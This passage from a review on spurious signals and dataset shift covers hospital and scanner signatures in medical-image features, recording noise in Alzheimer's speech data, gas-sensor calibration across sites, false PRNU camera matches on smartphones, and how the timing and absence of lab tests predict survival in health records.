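Vanchhay, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination*, tested mean-centring on 5,036 slides of stomach tissue from five Korean hospitals. About a third of the slides showed cancer. They computed features with a fixed foundation model, trained classifiers on data from four hospitals and tested them on the fifth, holding out each hospital in turn.

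The team measured site decodability by predicting each slide's hospital from the 15 slides with the most similar features. Accuracy was 0.910 before centring and 0.709 after it, compared with 0.52 for always guessing the largest hospital. Centring had a much smaller effect on cancer detection. The AUC of the team's own classifier, averaged over the five held-out hospitals, rose from 0.820 to 0.827, a difference that could be chance. Two simpler classifiers gained 0.008 and 0.009, and a third lost 0.002. No classifier clearly gained when the team calculated a single AUC over all the slides.

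After centring, the remaining signal could still identify the hospital. Whitening and a related method called CORAL removed more of it, cutting hospital identification to below 0.59, close to guessing, but this did not improve cancer detection, where the AUCs were 0.825 and 0.814.

Centring needs little data from a new hospital. Estimating the hospital's mean from ten unlabelled slides gave an AUC within 0.001 of that from using all its slides. Even the new hospital's mean seems to have hardly mattered, since subtracting the average of the four training hospitals' means instead lowered the AUC by only 0.002. Many of the remaining false alarms came from normal tissue whose structure resembled a tumour's, and no scanner correction would fix those.

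*Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions* (2026) reports a similar result for breast tissue. The features of benign slides at a new hospital had shifted almost exactly along the direction that distinguished that hospital from the training data. Erasing that direction and retraining, or matching each feature's mean and spread, raised specificity (the share of negative slides that a model correctly clears) by only 0.02 to 0.05 for three foundation models, even though both corrections seemed ideal for this kind of shift.

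### Brain scans and untrained networks

Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, asked where the site signal in a network's features comes from. The main dataset held brain MRI scans of 546 people from six sites. Rahbar compared three versions of one network: one trained on about 41,000 brain scans, one trained on CT scans, and one left untrained, with random weights. A linear classifier then predicted the site from each version's features, and its predictions were scored on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

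In the deepest layer, the two trained networks scored 0.95 and 0.93 for site, and the untrained one scored 0.96. The raw scan, shrunk to 12 by 12 by 12 values, scored 0.95 for site without any network, but only 0.33 for the person's sex. Adjusting for age, sex and autism diagnosis reduced the site score by at most 5%. The site signal is already in the scans and almost any network will pass it on, so a high site score is no evidence that a network learned to recognise scanners during training.

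Rahbar then removed the site signal. In the deepest layer, projection lowered the site score from 0.94 to 0.07 and ComBat lowered it to 0. At sites held out of training, the average accuracy for the two sexes was 0.58 without removal, 0.63 with projection and 0.62 with ComBat. Neither gain was statistically significant.

Removing the site signal could harm segmentation, the task of outlining brain structures. Rahbar scored segmentation with the Dice coefficient, which measures overlap with reference outlines and is 1 for a perfect match. Before removal, a model trained on only two sites scored 0.84 at the others, so it transferred well despite a strong site signal. Deleting the site directions from the last layer made no difference, but deleting them from all five layers cut the score to 0.18. The score for the hippocampus, a small structure important for memory, fell from 0.83 to nearly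 0. Deleting the same number of random directions left the overall score at 0.83.

These directions evidently contained information about anatomy as well as site. The size of the drop is less certain, because the part of the model that draws the outlines was trained on the unaltered features. Retraining it after the removal might have made the drop smaller.

### Liver scans with each scanner held out

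Pritha, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift*, measured decodability and transfer separately. They used 460 MRI examinations from three scanners to predict the stage of liver scarring, from 1 to 4. Stage 4, cirrhosis, made up 38%, 61% and 52% of the cases on the three scanners, so the scanner alone gave some information about the stage. To keep this from inflating the results, they scored the model by its *concordance* within each scanner, which is the share of pairs of patients from the same scanner, but at different stages, that the model ranks correctly.

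When all three scanners contributed training data, a deep network scored 0.750 and a random forest (a large set of decision trees) using 198 hand-designed measurements scored 0.723, a difference that could be due to chance. Holding out each scanner in turn lowered the scores to 0.646 for the deep network and 0.561 for the random forest. Someone relying only on a conventional internal test would have had no good reason to prefer the deep network.

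Neither ComBat nor adversarial training closed the gap. After ComBat, a forest could still identify the scanner from the hand-designed measurements with an AUC of 0.999. This is compatible with Rahbar's result, because Rahbar used a linear classifier, and a forest can exploit differences that remain after the means and spreads match. How well the scanner can be identified therefore depends on the classifier used. Adversarial training made the scanner slightly harder to identify from the deep network but left the concordance about the same, at 0.640. Across 13 sets of features, the team found no significant relation between how well the features revealed the scanner and how well models using them transferred, but with so few sets they could easily have missed a moderate one.

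An error in the team's software gave much better evidence of reliance. The program that cropped the images had missed the liver in a quarter of the examinations, so most of the measurements from those examinations were recorded as zero. On two scanners, 74 of the 93 affected patients had cirrhosis, while on the third none of the 22 did. A forest trained on the first two scanners could learn to associate zeros with cirrhosis. Its AUC for cirrhosis on the third was 0.171, far below chance, compared with 0.726 when the training data included all three scanners. After the team corrected the error, the AUCs were 0.519 and 0.568, respectively. A model scores that far below chance only if it relies on a feature whose association with cirrhosis has reversed, and measuring scanner decodability would not have revealed that reliance.

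The researchers repeated the comparison on lymph-node slides from four hospitals. After they standardised the features within each hospital, a linear classifier could not identify the hospital at all. But tumour detection at a held-out hospital got worse, with the AUC for the best foundation model falling from 0.977 to 0.929.

Some of the practical harm from a new scanner comes from a cut-off that no longer suits it, which these methods don't necessarily fix. *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026) cites findings that rescanning a slide leaves the AUC largely stable but shifts the probabilities, so a fixed cut-off catches a different share of cases. On one of the liver scanners, the standard cut-off of 0.5 classified 39% of patients correctly for cirrhosis, compared with 74% for the best cut-off for that scanner. The 74% is optimistic because the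 team chose the cut-off using the same patients' diagnoses. In the breast study, resetting the cut-off with 100 local slides was not enough to restore performance.

### Confining the scanner to one replaceable part

Another option is to leave scanner differences in the images and build the model so that only one part has to handle them. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) did this for three-dimensional retinal scans at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. A first network labels each point in the scan as one of 15 classes, such as a retinal layer or a pocket of fluid. A second network uses only this map to recommend how urgently the patient needs to see a specialist.

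The first network learned from 877 scans in which people had outlined the tissue by hand on about three slices per scan. The second learned from 14,884 scans with known outcomes. On the original type of scanner, the system recommended the wrong referral for 5.5% of 997 patients. A single network that predicted the referral directly from the scan had the same error rate, so using two networks did not reduce accuracy.

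On a scanner from another manufacturer, the error rate was 46.6%. The first network mislabelled unfamiliar-looking tissue as extra retinal layers. The team outlined tissue on 152 scans from the new machine, retrained the first network on old and new scans together, and left the second unchanged. The error rate fell to 3.4%, or 4 of 116 patients. With so few patients, the true rate could be between about 1% and 9%, but the improvement is too large to be chance. For a third type of scanner, six outlined scans were enough to reduce the error rate from 16.4% to 9.8%.

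This approach avoids the problem of unequal patient mixes, because a person outlining tissue by hand records what is there, however many patients are ill. De Fauw and colleagues acknowledge that, because the map gives each point a single label, the approach won't work for diseases whose signs, such as subtle changes in texture, don't appear in the map. All the patients also came from one hospital group, so the experiment tested a change of scanner but not of referral habits or population.

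### A process model and a disease model

Lasko and colleagues want to extend this design to whole medical records. They propose a *process model* that estimates the hidden causes and effects of disease from what a hospital happened to record, and a *disease model* that uses those estimates to predict the outcome:

Process model: P(C, E | O, T, S)
Disease model: P(Z, Y | C, E)

As before, C and E are the causes and effects of the disease Z, O is the record, T the site, S the decisions about what to record, and Y the outcome. Each hospital would train its own process model, and all of them would share the disease model. Each hospital could then use what a billing code indicates about patients under its local rule, without that rule affecting the shared disease model.

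The proposal works only if the estimates of C and E are accurate, so it needs records with enough different observations to estimate these hidden variables well. The retinal team knew which variables they wanted and could label them by hand, but nobody can label the causes of a heart attack in a billing record. As a first step, Lasko and a colleague, Mesa, used a statistical method to infer 2,000 hidden variables from a large set of records, then used them to predict liver transplants ten years ahead. The strongest predictors matched the leading causes of liver cancer, in the right order. This is encouraging evidence that the variables are medically meaningful, but the study didn't test whether a disease model works at a second hospital.

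Lasko and colleagues also raise the objection that if every hospital must train a process model anyway, it could just retrain the whole model. They agree that this can work well, and defend the split mainly because it would separate knowledge about disease from knowledge about how hospitals operate. The split may also have a more practical benefit. Adapting the retinal system took 152 outlined scans and no new referral decisions, whereas training the original referral network took almost 15,000 referral decisions.

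In 2024 they knew of no implementation of the full strategy, and none seems to have appeared since. A result in *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (November 2026) helps explain why it is hard. In the paper's example, 30% of patients at one hospital and 70% at another are truly at high risk. At both, the recorded risk is wrong for 10% of patients, and the outcome occurs in 80% of high-risk and 20% of low-risk patients, so disease and recording work the same way. But of the patients recorded as high-risk, 79% are truly high-risk at the first hospital and 95% at the second. The outcome therefore occurs in 68% of patients recorded as high-risk at the first hospital and 77% at the second.

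An analyst who sees only the records could also explain this gap by assuming that the records are perfect and the disease behaves differently at each hospital. Both explanations fit the data exactly, no matter how many patients there are, but they imply different disease models. To choose between them, the analyst needs outside information, such as how often the records are wrong. In the retinal system, the outside information came from the people who outlined the tissue by hand.

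## Sensor noise outside the hospital: speech recordings, air monitors and camera identification

Researchers can often find the source of a pattern more easily in sensor data than in medical records, because they can change one thing at a time. They can cut the speech out of a recording, move a gas monitor to another town, or compare photographs from two phones of the same model. These experiments have traced one pattern to an accident of data collection, another to local weather and pollution, and a third to tiny manufacturing differences inside a camera.

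### Detecting Alzheimer's disease from silence

Alzheimer's disease affects memory and language, so researchers hope to detect it from the way people talk. Many have trained models on the Pitt corpus, the largest public collection of such recordings, in which older people describe a drawing known as the Cookie Theft. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, tested whether a model needs the speech at all. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's body language.)

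The team used the transcripts' timestamps to divide each recording into the participant's speech, the interviewer's speech and silence. They joined the silent pieces end to end so that a model couldn't use the length of individual pauses, which might be a real symptom. Then they fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0, a network that had already learned general features of speech, on different parts of the recordings. No participant appeared in both the training and the test data.

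For comparison, they used Mandarin recordings of the same task from a Shanghai hospital. They also used ADReSS and ADReSSo, two sets of Pitt recordings that research competition organisers had cleaned by removing noise and equalising the volume. They then cleaned the original Pitt recordings themselves in a similar way. The table gives the share of people the network classified correctly.

| Recordings | Whole recording | Participant's speech | Silence |
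|---|---|---|---|
| Pitt, original | 97.2% | 90.3% | 98.9% |
| Pitt, cleaned by Liu's team | 82.0% | 77.4% | 63.1% |
| Mandarin | 81.0% | 73.5% | 57.3% |
| ADReSS | 80.7% | not tested | 56.7% |
| ADReSSo | 77.7% | not tested | 61.3% |

On the original Pitt recordings, the network did better with silence than with speech. After cleaning, its accuracy on silence fell to 63.1%. About 63% of the Pitt participants had the disease, so a model could get that score by always predicting the disease. Cleaning the Mandarin recordings barely changed the accuracy on whole recordings (from 81.0% to 80.7%), which suggests that the procedure leaves real signs of the disease intact. The speech in the Pitt corpus therefore probably supports an accuracy of about 80%, and noise accounts for the rest of the 97.2%.

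Liu and colleagues also trained a network on the participants' speech and tested it on the interviewers'. It identified which participants had the disease 83.1% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the Mandarin recordings. This test is harder to interpret than the silence test, because an interviewer may speak differently to someone with dementia.

The team blames background noise and other recording conditions but does not establish what differed. It may have been the room, the equipment or the year, but the disease did not cause the difference. The link would hold in use only if a clinic recorded people with Alzheimer's disease under one set of conditions and healthy people under another, which would require already knowing the diagnosis. If a clinic records everyone in the same room with the same microphone, a model that relies on the noise will give everyone much the same answer. Testing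 on held-back Pitt recordings would not reveal the problem.

Other speech datasets may have the same fault, though the evidence is weaker. *All I Hear is Noise* (Jouaiti and Ma, 2026) compared classifiers using silence with classifiers using full recordings, in datasets for depression, Parkinson's disease and dysarthria, a disorder of the muscles used in speaking. The results are F1 scores, which penalise both missed cases and false alarms and equal 1 for a perfect classifier. With wav2vec features, the dysarthria classifier scored 0.90 on silence and 0.87 on the full recording, but that dataset has only 15 speakers, and the test used about three of them. For depression, both scores were 0.74, compared with about 0.66 for always answering "not depressed". In the two Parkinson's datasets, scores were lower on silence than on the full recording (0.46 against 0.74, and 0.65 against 0.75).

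Equalising the volume didn't solve the problem in the dysarthria recordings, where a model given only silence still scored 0.92 with another set of features. In a fifth dataset, in which every speaker stutters, a model could identify the recording location from silence alone, with a score of 0.89. This doesn't show that a diagnostic model would rely on the location. Jouaiti and Ma add that they have not identified the cues or shown that these account for all of the accuracy.

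### Gas sensors calibrated beside a reference station

A low-cost electrochemical gas sensor produces a voltage that rises with the concentration of its target gas. The voltage also depends on temperature, humidity, air pressure and other gases. To correct for these, researchers place the sensor beside an official monitoring station for some weeks and fit a model that converts its readings into the station's:

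ŷ = h(v_NO₂, v_O₃, v_CO, temperature, pressure, humidity)

Here ŷ is the estimated concentration of nitrogen dioxide (NO₂) or ozone (O₃), and each v is the voltage of one gas sensor.

Temperature can improve this estimate in two ways. Heat alters the sensor's voltage, and a correction for that effect should be valid anywhere. Temperature also correlates with the pollution itself, because sunshine produces ozone and traffic follows a daily cycle, but this correlation depends on the place and the season. Fitting the model to one station's data mixes the two effects.

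Suppose a properly corrected sensor has a typical error of 7.5 parts per billion (ppb), and a guess from temperature alone does equally well at the station. If the two errors are independent, the best local model weights the two estimates equally, which reduces the error to 7.5/√2, or 5.3 ppb. If the sensor is then moved to a town with 10 ppb more gas at every temperature, the guess from temperature is on average 10 ppb too low, so the combined estimate is 5 ppb too low. The typical error rises to √(5.3² + 5²), or 7.3 ppb, which is barely better than the corrected sensor alone.

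Vikram, Collier-Oxandale and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating and improving the reliability of gas-phase sensor system calibrations*, measured this loss with nine sensor packages at three official stations in California. One station was in a residential area near San Diego, another near a border crossing used by heavy lorries, and the third in a farming and oil-producing area 250 miles to the north. The team started three packages at each station and rotated them over about six months so that every package spent time at all three.

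They compared linear regression, which gives each input a fixed weight, with more flexible models, including a random forest. The table gives the average size of the error in ppb, averaged over the test stations.

| Calibrated at | NO₂, random forest | NO₂, linear | Ozone, random forest | Ozone, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test station | 1.3 | 4.7 | 1.7 | 6.3 |
| One other station | 6.4 | 7.8 | 11.0 | 11.1 |
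| Both other stations | 5.5 | 6.8 | 8.9 | 10.4 |
| All three stations | 1.7 | 5.5 | 2.2 | 7.8 |

Moving a sensor multiplied the random forest's error by about five for NO₂ and six for ozone, while the linear model's error less than doubled. The random forest was still at least as accurate as the linear model after the move, but the results show that a flexible model's error at its original site is a poor guide to its error elsewhere. Vikram and colleagues recommend linear regression to users who need to know in advance how large the error is likely to be.

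An error of 6.4 ppb is large when the stations' average NO₂ levels were only 10 to 13 ppb. For three of the six possible moves between stations, the random forest's squared error for NO₂ was on average larger than that from always predicting the new station's mean. The linear model's was larger for five of the six.

Vikram and colleagues review earlier studies with conflicting results about which kind of model works best. Casey and Hannigan found that linear models performed better when sensors were exposed to new pollution sources or the calibration was old. Bigi and colleagues moved nitrogen oxide sensors from a rural site to two urban ones and got the best results from a random forest, with average errors of 2 to 4 ppb.

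The random forest's measured error at the home site is probably too low, because the team chose test minutes at random from the same weeks as the training data, and most had near-identical neighbours in the training set. Moving a package also meant testing it in a different season, so some of the increase in error may come from the change of season or from ageing of the sensor. Gäbel and Hertig, who tested recalibration schedules for ozone and particle sensors, note that both effects make periodic recalibration necessary even for a sensor that stays in one place.

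Vikram and colleagues describe the failure as overfitting, partly because large errors occurred at humidity levels that the training data covered. But the random forest did well on new data from the same station, so an unstable feature seems a more likely cause than overfitting in the sense used here.

Much of the added error was *bias*, a consistent over- or underestimate. Subtracting a constant would correct it, but the constant is hard to find without a reference monitor, because a sensor that reads 5 ppb higher after a move may be biased or may be in dirtier air. Subtracting each location's average, as with the stomach slides, would also erase the real differences in pollution that the sensor is meant to measure.

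Training at two other stations instead of one reduced the random forest's NO₂ error from 6.4 to 5.5 ppb. Adding data from the test station reduced it to 1.7 ppb. The researchers had expected the second station to help more, and concluded that the models improved mainly where training and test conditions overlapped. They also tried a network with a small first stage for each sensor and a second stage shared by all sensors, somewhat like the two-part retinal system. Its error was 0 to 11% lower than the random forest's for NO₂ and 6 to 13% lower for ozone.

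Recent studies still find that calibration depends on location. *Geographically Weighted Regression for Air Quality Low-Cost Sensor Calibration* (2025) lets the calibration weights vary across a city, so that sensors without a station beside them can use weights estimated from stations elsewhere. Each of the five sensors without a station produced between 21 and 107 negative concentrations, which are physically impossible, in about 1,300 readings. The two sensors with the most were near industrial stations, but their surroundings were very different from those of the stations. Counting negative values misses some errors, because a positive reading can also be wrong.

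A single correction may not work even within one room. For *Low-Cost Sensor Calibration for Indoor Air Quality Monitoring*, Yun, Ahn and colleagues (2026) placed pairs of sensors, one cheaper and one used as a reference, at five spots in a university laboratory for six months. On average, the cheaper carbon monoxide sensor read 1.8 parts per million above the reference near the window and 3.7 above it near the entrance. The team attributes such differences to placement and environmental conditions. But each spot had its own devices, and even the reference sensors were inexpensive, so the devices themselves could also have caused the differences. Rotating them between spots, as Vikram's team did, would have helped to separate the effects of device and location.

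Flexible models still perform well when the sensors stay beside a reference monitor. In *Machine Learning Calibration of Low-Cost Air Quality Gas Sensors*, Ioannidis (2026) got the best results from a random forest on six months of data from Nicosia. The Californian results give reason to doubt that the model would be as accurate if those sensors were moved.

### The fixed pattern in a camera's pixels

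Investigators sometimes need to know which camera took a photograph, and here the mark left by the device is exactly what they want to find. Small manufacturing differences make each pixel of a camera's sensor respond slightly too strongly or too weakly to light. The resulting pattern is called *photo-response non-uniformity* (PRNU). The usual model of an image is

I = I₀ + I₀K + Θ,

where I is the recorded image, I₀ is the scene as a perfect sensor would record it, K is the pattern and Θ is all other noise. The multiplication is pixel by pixel. If K is 0.01 at some pixel, that pixel records 101 where it should record 100, and 202 where it should record 200. In a completely black area the pattern leaves no trace.

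Lukáš, Fridrich and Goljan introduced a way to identify cameras from this pattern in 2006. An examiner collects a set of photographs from the suspect camera and subtracts a denoised version of each photograph from the original. The remainder, W, contains the pattern along with random noise and some leftover detail from the scene. Combining many photographs cancels most of what changes from one to the next and leaves an estimate of the pattern. A later version of the method gives more weight to bright pixels, which show the pattern more strongly:

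K̂ = Σ WᵢIᵢ / Σ Iᵢ²,

where the sums run over the photographs. To test a disputed photograph, the examiner computes its remainder W and correlates it with IK̂, the pattern that the suspect camera should have left in that image.

To judge whether the correlation is high enough, examiners compare it with the correlations they get after shifting the pattern sideways or up and down. The shifted pixels no longer line up with the photograph's, so these correlations show what chance produces. The *peak-to-correlation energy* (PCE) is the squared correlation at the best position divided by the average squared correlation at the others. Examiners commonly declare a match when the PCE exceeds 60, which requires a correlation nearly eight times the typical chance value (√60 ≈ 7.7).

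The pattern is part of the physical sensor, so it stays the same over time and across images, whatever the camera photographs. Its link to the camera's identity is also unusually reliable because the sensor itself produces the pattern, whereas the noise in the Pitt corpus only happened to correlate with the diagnosis.

Large tests supported the method on older cameras. *Large scale test of sensor fingerprint camera identification* (Goljan, Fridrich and Filler, 2009) covered more than a million images from 6,896 cameras of 150 models. *A leak in PRNU based source identification. Questioning fingerprint uniqueness* (Iuliani, Fontani and Piva, 2020) reports that earlier research had put the rate of false matches below 0.1% at the threshold of 60. Police use the method in serious cases, including child sexual exploitation, and prosecutors have used it in court.

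### False matches between phones of the same model

Newer phones process images heavily before saving them. To see whether this affected the method, Iuliani and colleagues downloaded about 25,000 photographs from 372 phones of 45 models. They estimated each phone's pattern from 20 to 35 photographs and compared it with photographs that other people had taken on other phones of the same model, so any match was false.

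Most models had few or no false matches, but 18.1% of the comparisons for the Samsung Galaxy S10 exceeded the threshold of 60, as did 28.6% for the Huawei P20 Pro and 8.5% for the iPhone 11 Pro. The Samsung and Huawei figures are for one resolution setting each. False matches often scored well above the median for true ones, so a threshold high enough to exclude them would also have rejected many true matches. The iPhone images had location tags from distant places, so the supposedly different iPhones were unlikely to be the same phone.

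Software probably adds a pattern that is identical on every phone that runs it. If so, the remainder from a photograph contains both K, which is unique to the phone, and the shared pattern S. The estimate from any other phone of that model contains a different K but the same S, so the remainder and the estimate match on S.

Iuliani and colleagues found some support for this but no single cause. Most of the false matches on the iPhone 11 Pro involved photographs taken in portrait mode, which processes the background. The Huawei Mate 20 Pro had a false-match rate of 27.4% at 20 megapixels and 0% at its full 40, which points to the step that merges neighbouring pixels to make a smaller image. But the Huawei P30 Lite also merges pixels and had almost no false matches.

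The latest results suggest that each camera's individual noise pattern survives in images from modern smartphones. In *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones*, Loison, Bammey and colleagues (2026) tested 30 recent phones from Google, Samsung and Apple, comparing only phones with the same model and software version. The usual threshold was too low to be useful, and they had to set it between 213 and 2,652, depending on the phone and its software, to keep false matches down to 5%. At that false-match rate, the standard test detected only 11.2% of true matches on the iPhone 17 Pro Max running iOS 26.1.

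The team then subtracted the shared part of the score. For each photograph, they took the suspect phone's score and deducted the average score of the other phones in the group:

ΔPCE = PCE(suspect phone) − average PCE(other phones of the same model and software)

A pattern that the software puts in every photograph raises all the scores, so subtracting the average removes most of its effect. These are the shares of true matches that each test recognised at a 5% rate of false matches:

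| Phone and software | Standard score | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 17 Pro Max, iOS 26.1 | 11.2% | 93.8% |
| iPhone 17 Pro Max, iOS 26.2 | 13.8% | 90.0% |
| Google Pixel 10 Pro | 50.8% | 60.0% |
| Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra, one of three versions | 30.0% | 44.0% |

The improvement on the iPhones is too large to dismiss, but the method isn't ready for criminal cases. Courts would need a false-match rate far below 5%, and the researchers couldn't reliably test lower rates with at most six phones in each group.

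The test also assumes that one of the candidate phones took the photograph. When the suspect phone is the wrong one, the group average includes the right phone's high score, which lowers the suspect phone's result. With only two candidates, the wrong phone's result is the right phone's with the sign reversed. The experiment therefore shows that examiners can often tell which of several phones took a photograph. But an investigator with one seized phone usually needs to know whether that phone took it, and the real source may be a phone nobody has examined. Loison and colleagues suggest comparing against a fixed set of phones known not to be the source, but they have not yet tested this.

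### Cause, persistence and what broke the link

| Case | Cause of the pattern | How long it lasts | What broke the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's speech recordings | Recording conditions that differed between ill and healthy participants | Unknown, and tied to one dataset | Cleaning the audio; in a clinic, recording everyone the same way |
| Gas sensors | Weather and pollution that vary together at one place | As long as local conditions stay similar | Moving the sensor, and probably the change of season |
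| Camera identification | Manufacturing differences between pixels | Constant over time, as far as tests show | Software that adds the same pattern to many phones |

A prediction can fail even when the pattern it relies on lasts. The hum in a recording room could stay the same for decades without being any help in predicting the next patient's condition. The effect of heat on a gas sensor's voltage carries over to a new town, but the local relation between heat and pollution may not. In the phones, the individual pattern and its link to the sensor both seem to have survived, but the rule that a PCE above 60 could come only from the same device failed.

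Removing the noise from the Pitt recordings loses no useful information, because the noise never carried any about the disease. A gas sensor needs the temperature correction in its calibration, so it is better to recalibrate the sensor under the conditions of use than to remove temperature. Examiners identifying a phone by its camera have to remove one artefact to use another, and they can do so only if they have other phones that share the unwanted pattern.

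## Laboratory tests: predicting from when a test was ordered

In laboratory records, the useful pattern often comes from people's decisions about which tests to run and when. A blood test ordered in the middle of the night suggests that a doctor was worried, so a model can use the time of the order to predict how the patient will fare, even if the result is normal.

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how well the timing of laboratory tests predicts survival. They took the records of 669,452 patients seen at two large Boston hospitals in the year from July 2005, and predicted which of them would be alive three years after that year ended. They built separate models for each of 272 kinds of test. Some models used the test result and the laboratory's mark for a high or low value. Others instead used the hour, the day of the week and how recently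 the patient had had the same test. All the models also used age, sex and race.

For 233 of the 272 tests (86%), whether doctors ordered the test was associated with survival, regardless of the result. Patients who had the test ordered had lower odds of survival for 211 of these tests, and the association was among the strongest for blood gases. They had higher odds for the other 22, which include cholesterol and prostate tests that doctors at the two hospitals typically order at routine check-ups.

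The team could compare models using two consecutive tests for 210 kinds of test. For 36 of those, neither timing nor results improved on predictions from age, sex and race. For 118 of the other 174 (68%), timing predicted survival better than the result did, though the best model used both for 127 of the 174. The best single predictor was the time since the previous test for 76 of the 210, the result for 56 and the hour of day for 47.

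Agniel and colleagues deliberately kept the models simple, with one kind of test in each. The hour a test was ordered might improve predictions less in a model that also included the patient's diagnoses and medicines.

### A normal result at 3 a.m.

The hour at which a test is ordered is a proxy for where the patient is and what the doctor thinks. Suppose a doctor orders a white-cell count at 3 a.m. and the result is normal. Clinics are closed, so the patient is probably in a hospital bed or the emergency department. The doctor may also have decided that the test couldn't wait until morning, perhaps because of the patient's breathing or colour, which the record may not mention. A normal count rules out some causes for concern but not the others.

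The figures from Boston, where the clearest contrast was at 4 a.m., fit this account:

| When the white-cell test took place | Result | Alive three years later |
|---|---|---|
| 4 a.m. | Normal | 85.4% |
| 4 p.m. | Low / high | 93.0% / 91.4% |
| Sunday | Normal | 87.8% |
| Wednesday | Low / high | 87.4% / 88.8% |
| Less than a day after the previous test | Normal | 78.9% |
| At least a year after the previous test | Low / high | 97.4% / 95.3% |

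Patients with a normal count at 4 a.m. did worse than patients with an abnormal count at 4 p.m. The clinical setting, such as a ward or a clinic, explained only part of the link between the hour of the test and survival. Agniel and colleagues caution that biology may explain part of the rest, because some laboratory values vary over the day even in controlled conditions.

The meaning of a test's hour also depends on the hospital's routine. ACP Hospitalist's *Most daily blood draws were collected during traditional sleep hours* (2023) reports that staff at one US teaching hospital took about 39% of ward blood samples between 4 and 6:59 a.m. At such a hospital, an early sample may mean only that the patient is on a ward where staff draw everyone's blood before the morning round. Collection times at the hospital studied moved slightly later between 2016 and 2019. Some hospitals are trying to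 change their routines, and *Evaluation of the Order SMARTT* describes an initiative to reduce blood draws and let patients sleep.

Such a change could make a model underestimate risk. Suppose a hospital tests 1,000 patients at 4 a.m., 900 routinely and 100 urgently. If 10% of the routine patients and 40% of the urgent ones die, 130 of the 1,000 die, so a model learns to predict a 13% risk of death for patients tested at that hour. The hospital then moves its routine draws to 7 a.m., with no change in patients' health or in how doctors decide whom to test urgently. Only the 100 urgent patients are still tested at 4 a.m., and the model predicts 13 deaths among them when there will be 40.

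Agniel and colleagues conclude that researchers who ignore how care generates the data can easily get biased or nonsensical findings, and that the records are unsuitable for many questions without that context. They add that by modelling the process explicitly, researchers can learn things about patients' health that the test results don't show. The study is strong evidence that the timing of tests predicts survival at the two hospitals studied, but it didn't test whether the same relation holds elsewhere. The team warns that a survival model built this way might be useful only at those hospitals and would need updating as care changed.

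Doctors may also learn little from such a model. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, trained models on 42.9 million admissions using only administrative data generated by clinicians' actions. With demographic data, admission details and first-day charges, the AUC for death in hospital was 0.89, close to published results for models using the full record. The comparison is rough because the published models used other patients, but it suggests that much of a model's accuracy can come from what clinicians have already decided to do. A prediction that only repeats the clinicians' suspicion may still help a manager plan beds, but it won't help the doctor who ordered the test.

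### How a missing test enters a model

Informative presence is common because most tests are optional. *Prediction Modeling from an EHR-Derived Allostatic Load Index with Informatively Missing Biomarkers* (2026) examined the records of 707 patients at a hospital in North Carolina. Every patient had a blood-pressure reading, but more than 99% had no result for C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation whose test must be specially ordered. Whether doctors order a test can also depend on the value it would reveal. *Prediction-based Inference in Electronic Health Record (EHR)-linked Biobanks with Clinically Informative Outcomes* (2026) gives the example of HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, which doctors tend to order when they suspect diabetes.

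Keeping only the patients with plenty of results doesn't solve the problem, because the study would then over-represent sick patients. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care. Patients in class 4 of the anaesthetists' scale, who have severe, life-threatening disease, had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients in class 1.

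Most models need a number in every cell, so the modeller has to fill in any missing result. Some estimate it from the patient's other data, which is called *imputation*. Others assume that the result would have been normal. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025), on predicting bloodstream infections, also tried filling in a fixed value and adding a *missing indicator*, a separate yes-or-no variable that records whether the test is absent. Another common choice is a placeholder such as −1.

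Entering a placeholder for a missing test result lets the model use whether the test was ordered, even if the modeller didn't intend it to. For example, lactate builds up in the blood in severe infection, and a modeller might enter −1 for patients who had no lactate test. Because real lactate levels are never negative, a decision tree can find every untested patient by checking whether the value is below zero. A linear model that links higher lactate to higher risk treats −1 as an exceptionally healthy result, so it gives untested patients a lower risk than any tested patient who is otherwise the same.

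The ordering decision can improve predictions. Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, demonstrated this with 20,000 simulated patients. The outcome depended on a measurable quantity and on a hidden one, and doctors tended to skip the test when both were low. Groenwold built one model that filled in a fixed value and used a missing indicator, and another that used imputation, then changed the doctors' habits. These are the AUCs:

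| Who gets the test when the model is in use | Fixed value and indicator | Imputation |
|---|---|---|
| Same habits as in the training data | 0.699 | 0.622 |
| Everyone | 0.663 | 0.663 |
| A random half of patients | 0.541 | 0.663 |

When testing habits stayed the same, the model with the indicator did better than a model trained and tested with a result for every patient (0.663), because a missing test carried information about the hidden quantity. When testing became random, the model with the indicator ranked patients little better than chance. When everyone got the test, it overestimated the average risk by about 10 percentage points, because mostly higher-risk patients had results in its training data. The figures for imputation are probably too favourable, since Groenwold filled in missing results using the outcome, which nobody knows when making a prediction.

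Using the model can change which tests doctors order. If doctors learn that ordering a cholesterol test raises the predicted risk whatever the result, they may order it for different patients, and a missing test will no longer be informative. Groenwold expects this to happen more with a printed score chart, where doctors can see each input, than with software that reads the record in the background.

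### Separating the result from the decision

A model may use both a patient's lactate level and the decision to measure it. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (Shahin and colleagues, November 2026) proves that when the decision depends on the level, researchers can't tell from a single dataset how much of the model's accuracy comes from each.

Suppose that 600 patients had no lactate test and 60 of them died. If nearly all of those 60 had high lactate and almost none of the survivors did, a test would have predicted the deaths very well. If high lactate was equally common in both groups, a test would have been useless. The records would be the same in both cases. In a small example, Shahin and colleagues fill in the unseen values in two ways that both fit the records. Together, the lactate level and the ordering decision provide 0.247 bits of information about the outcome in one case and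 0.556 bits in the other.

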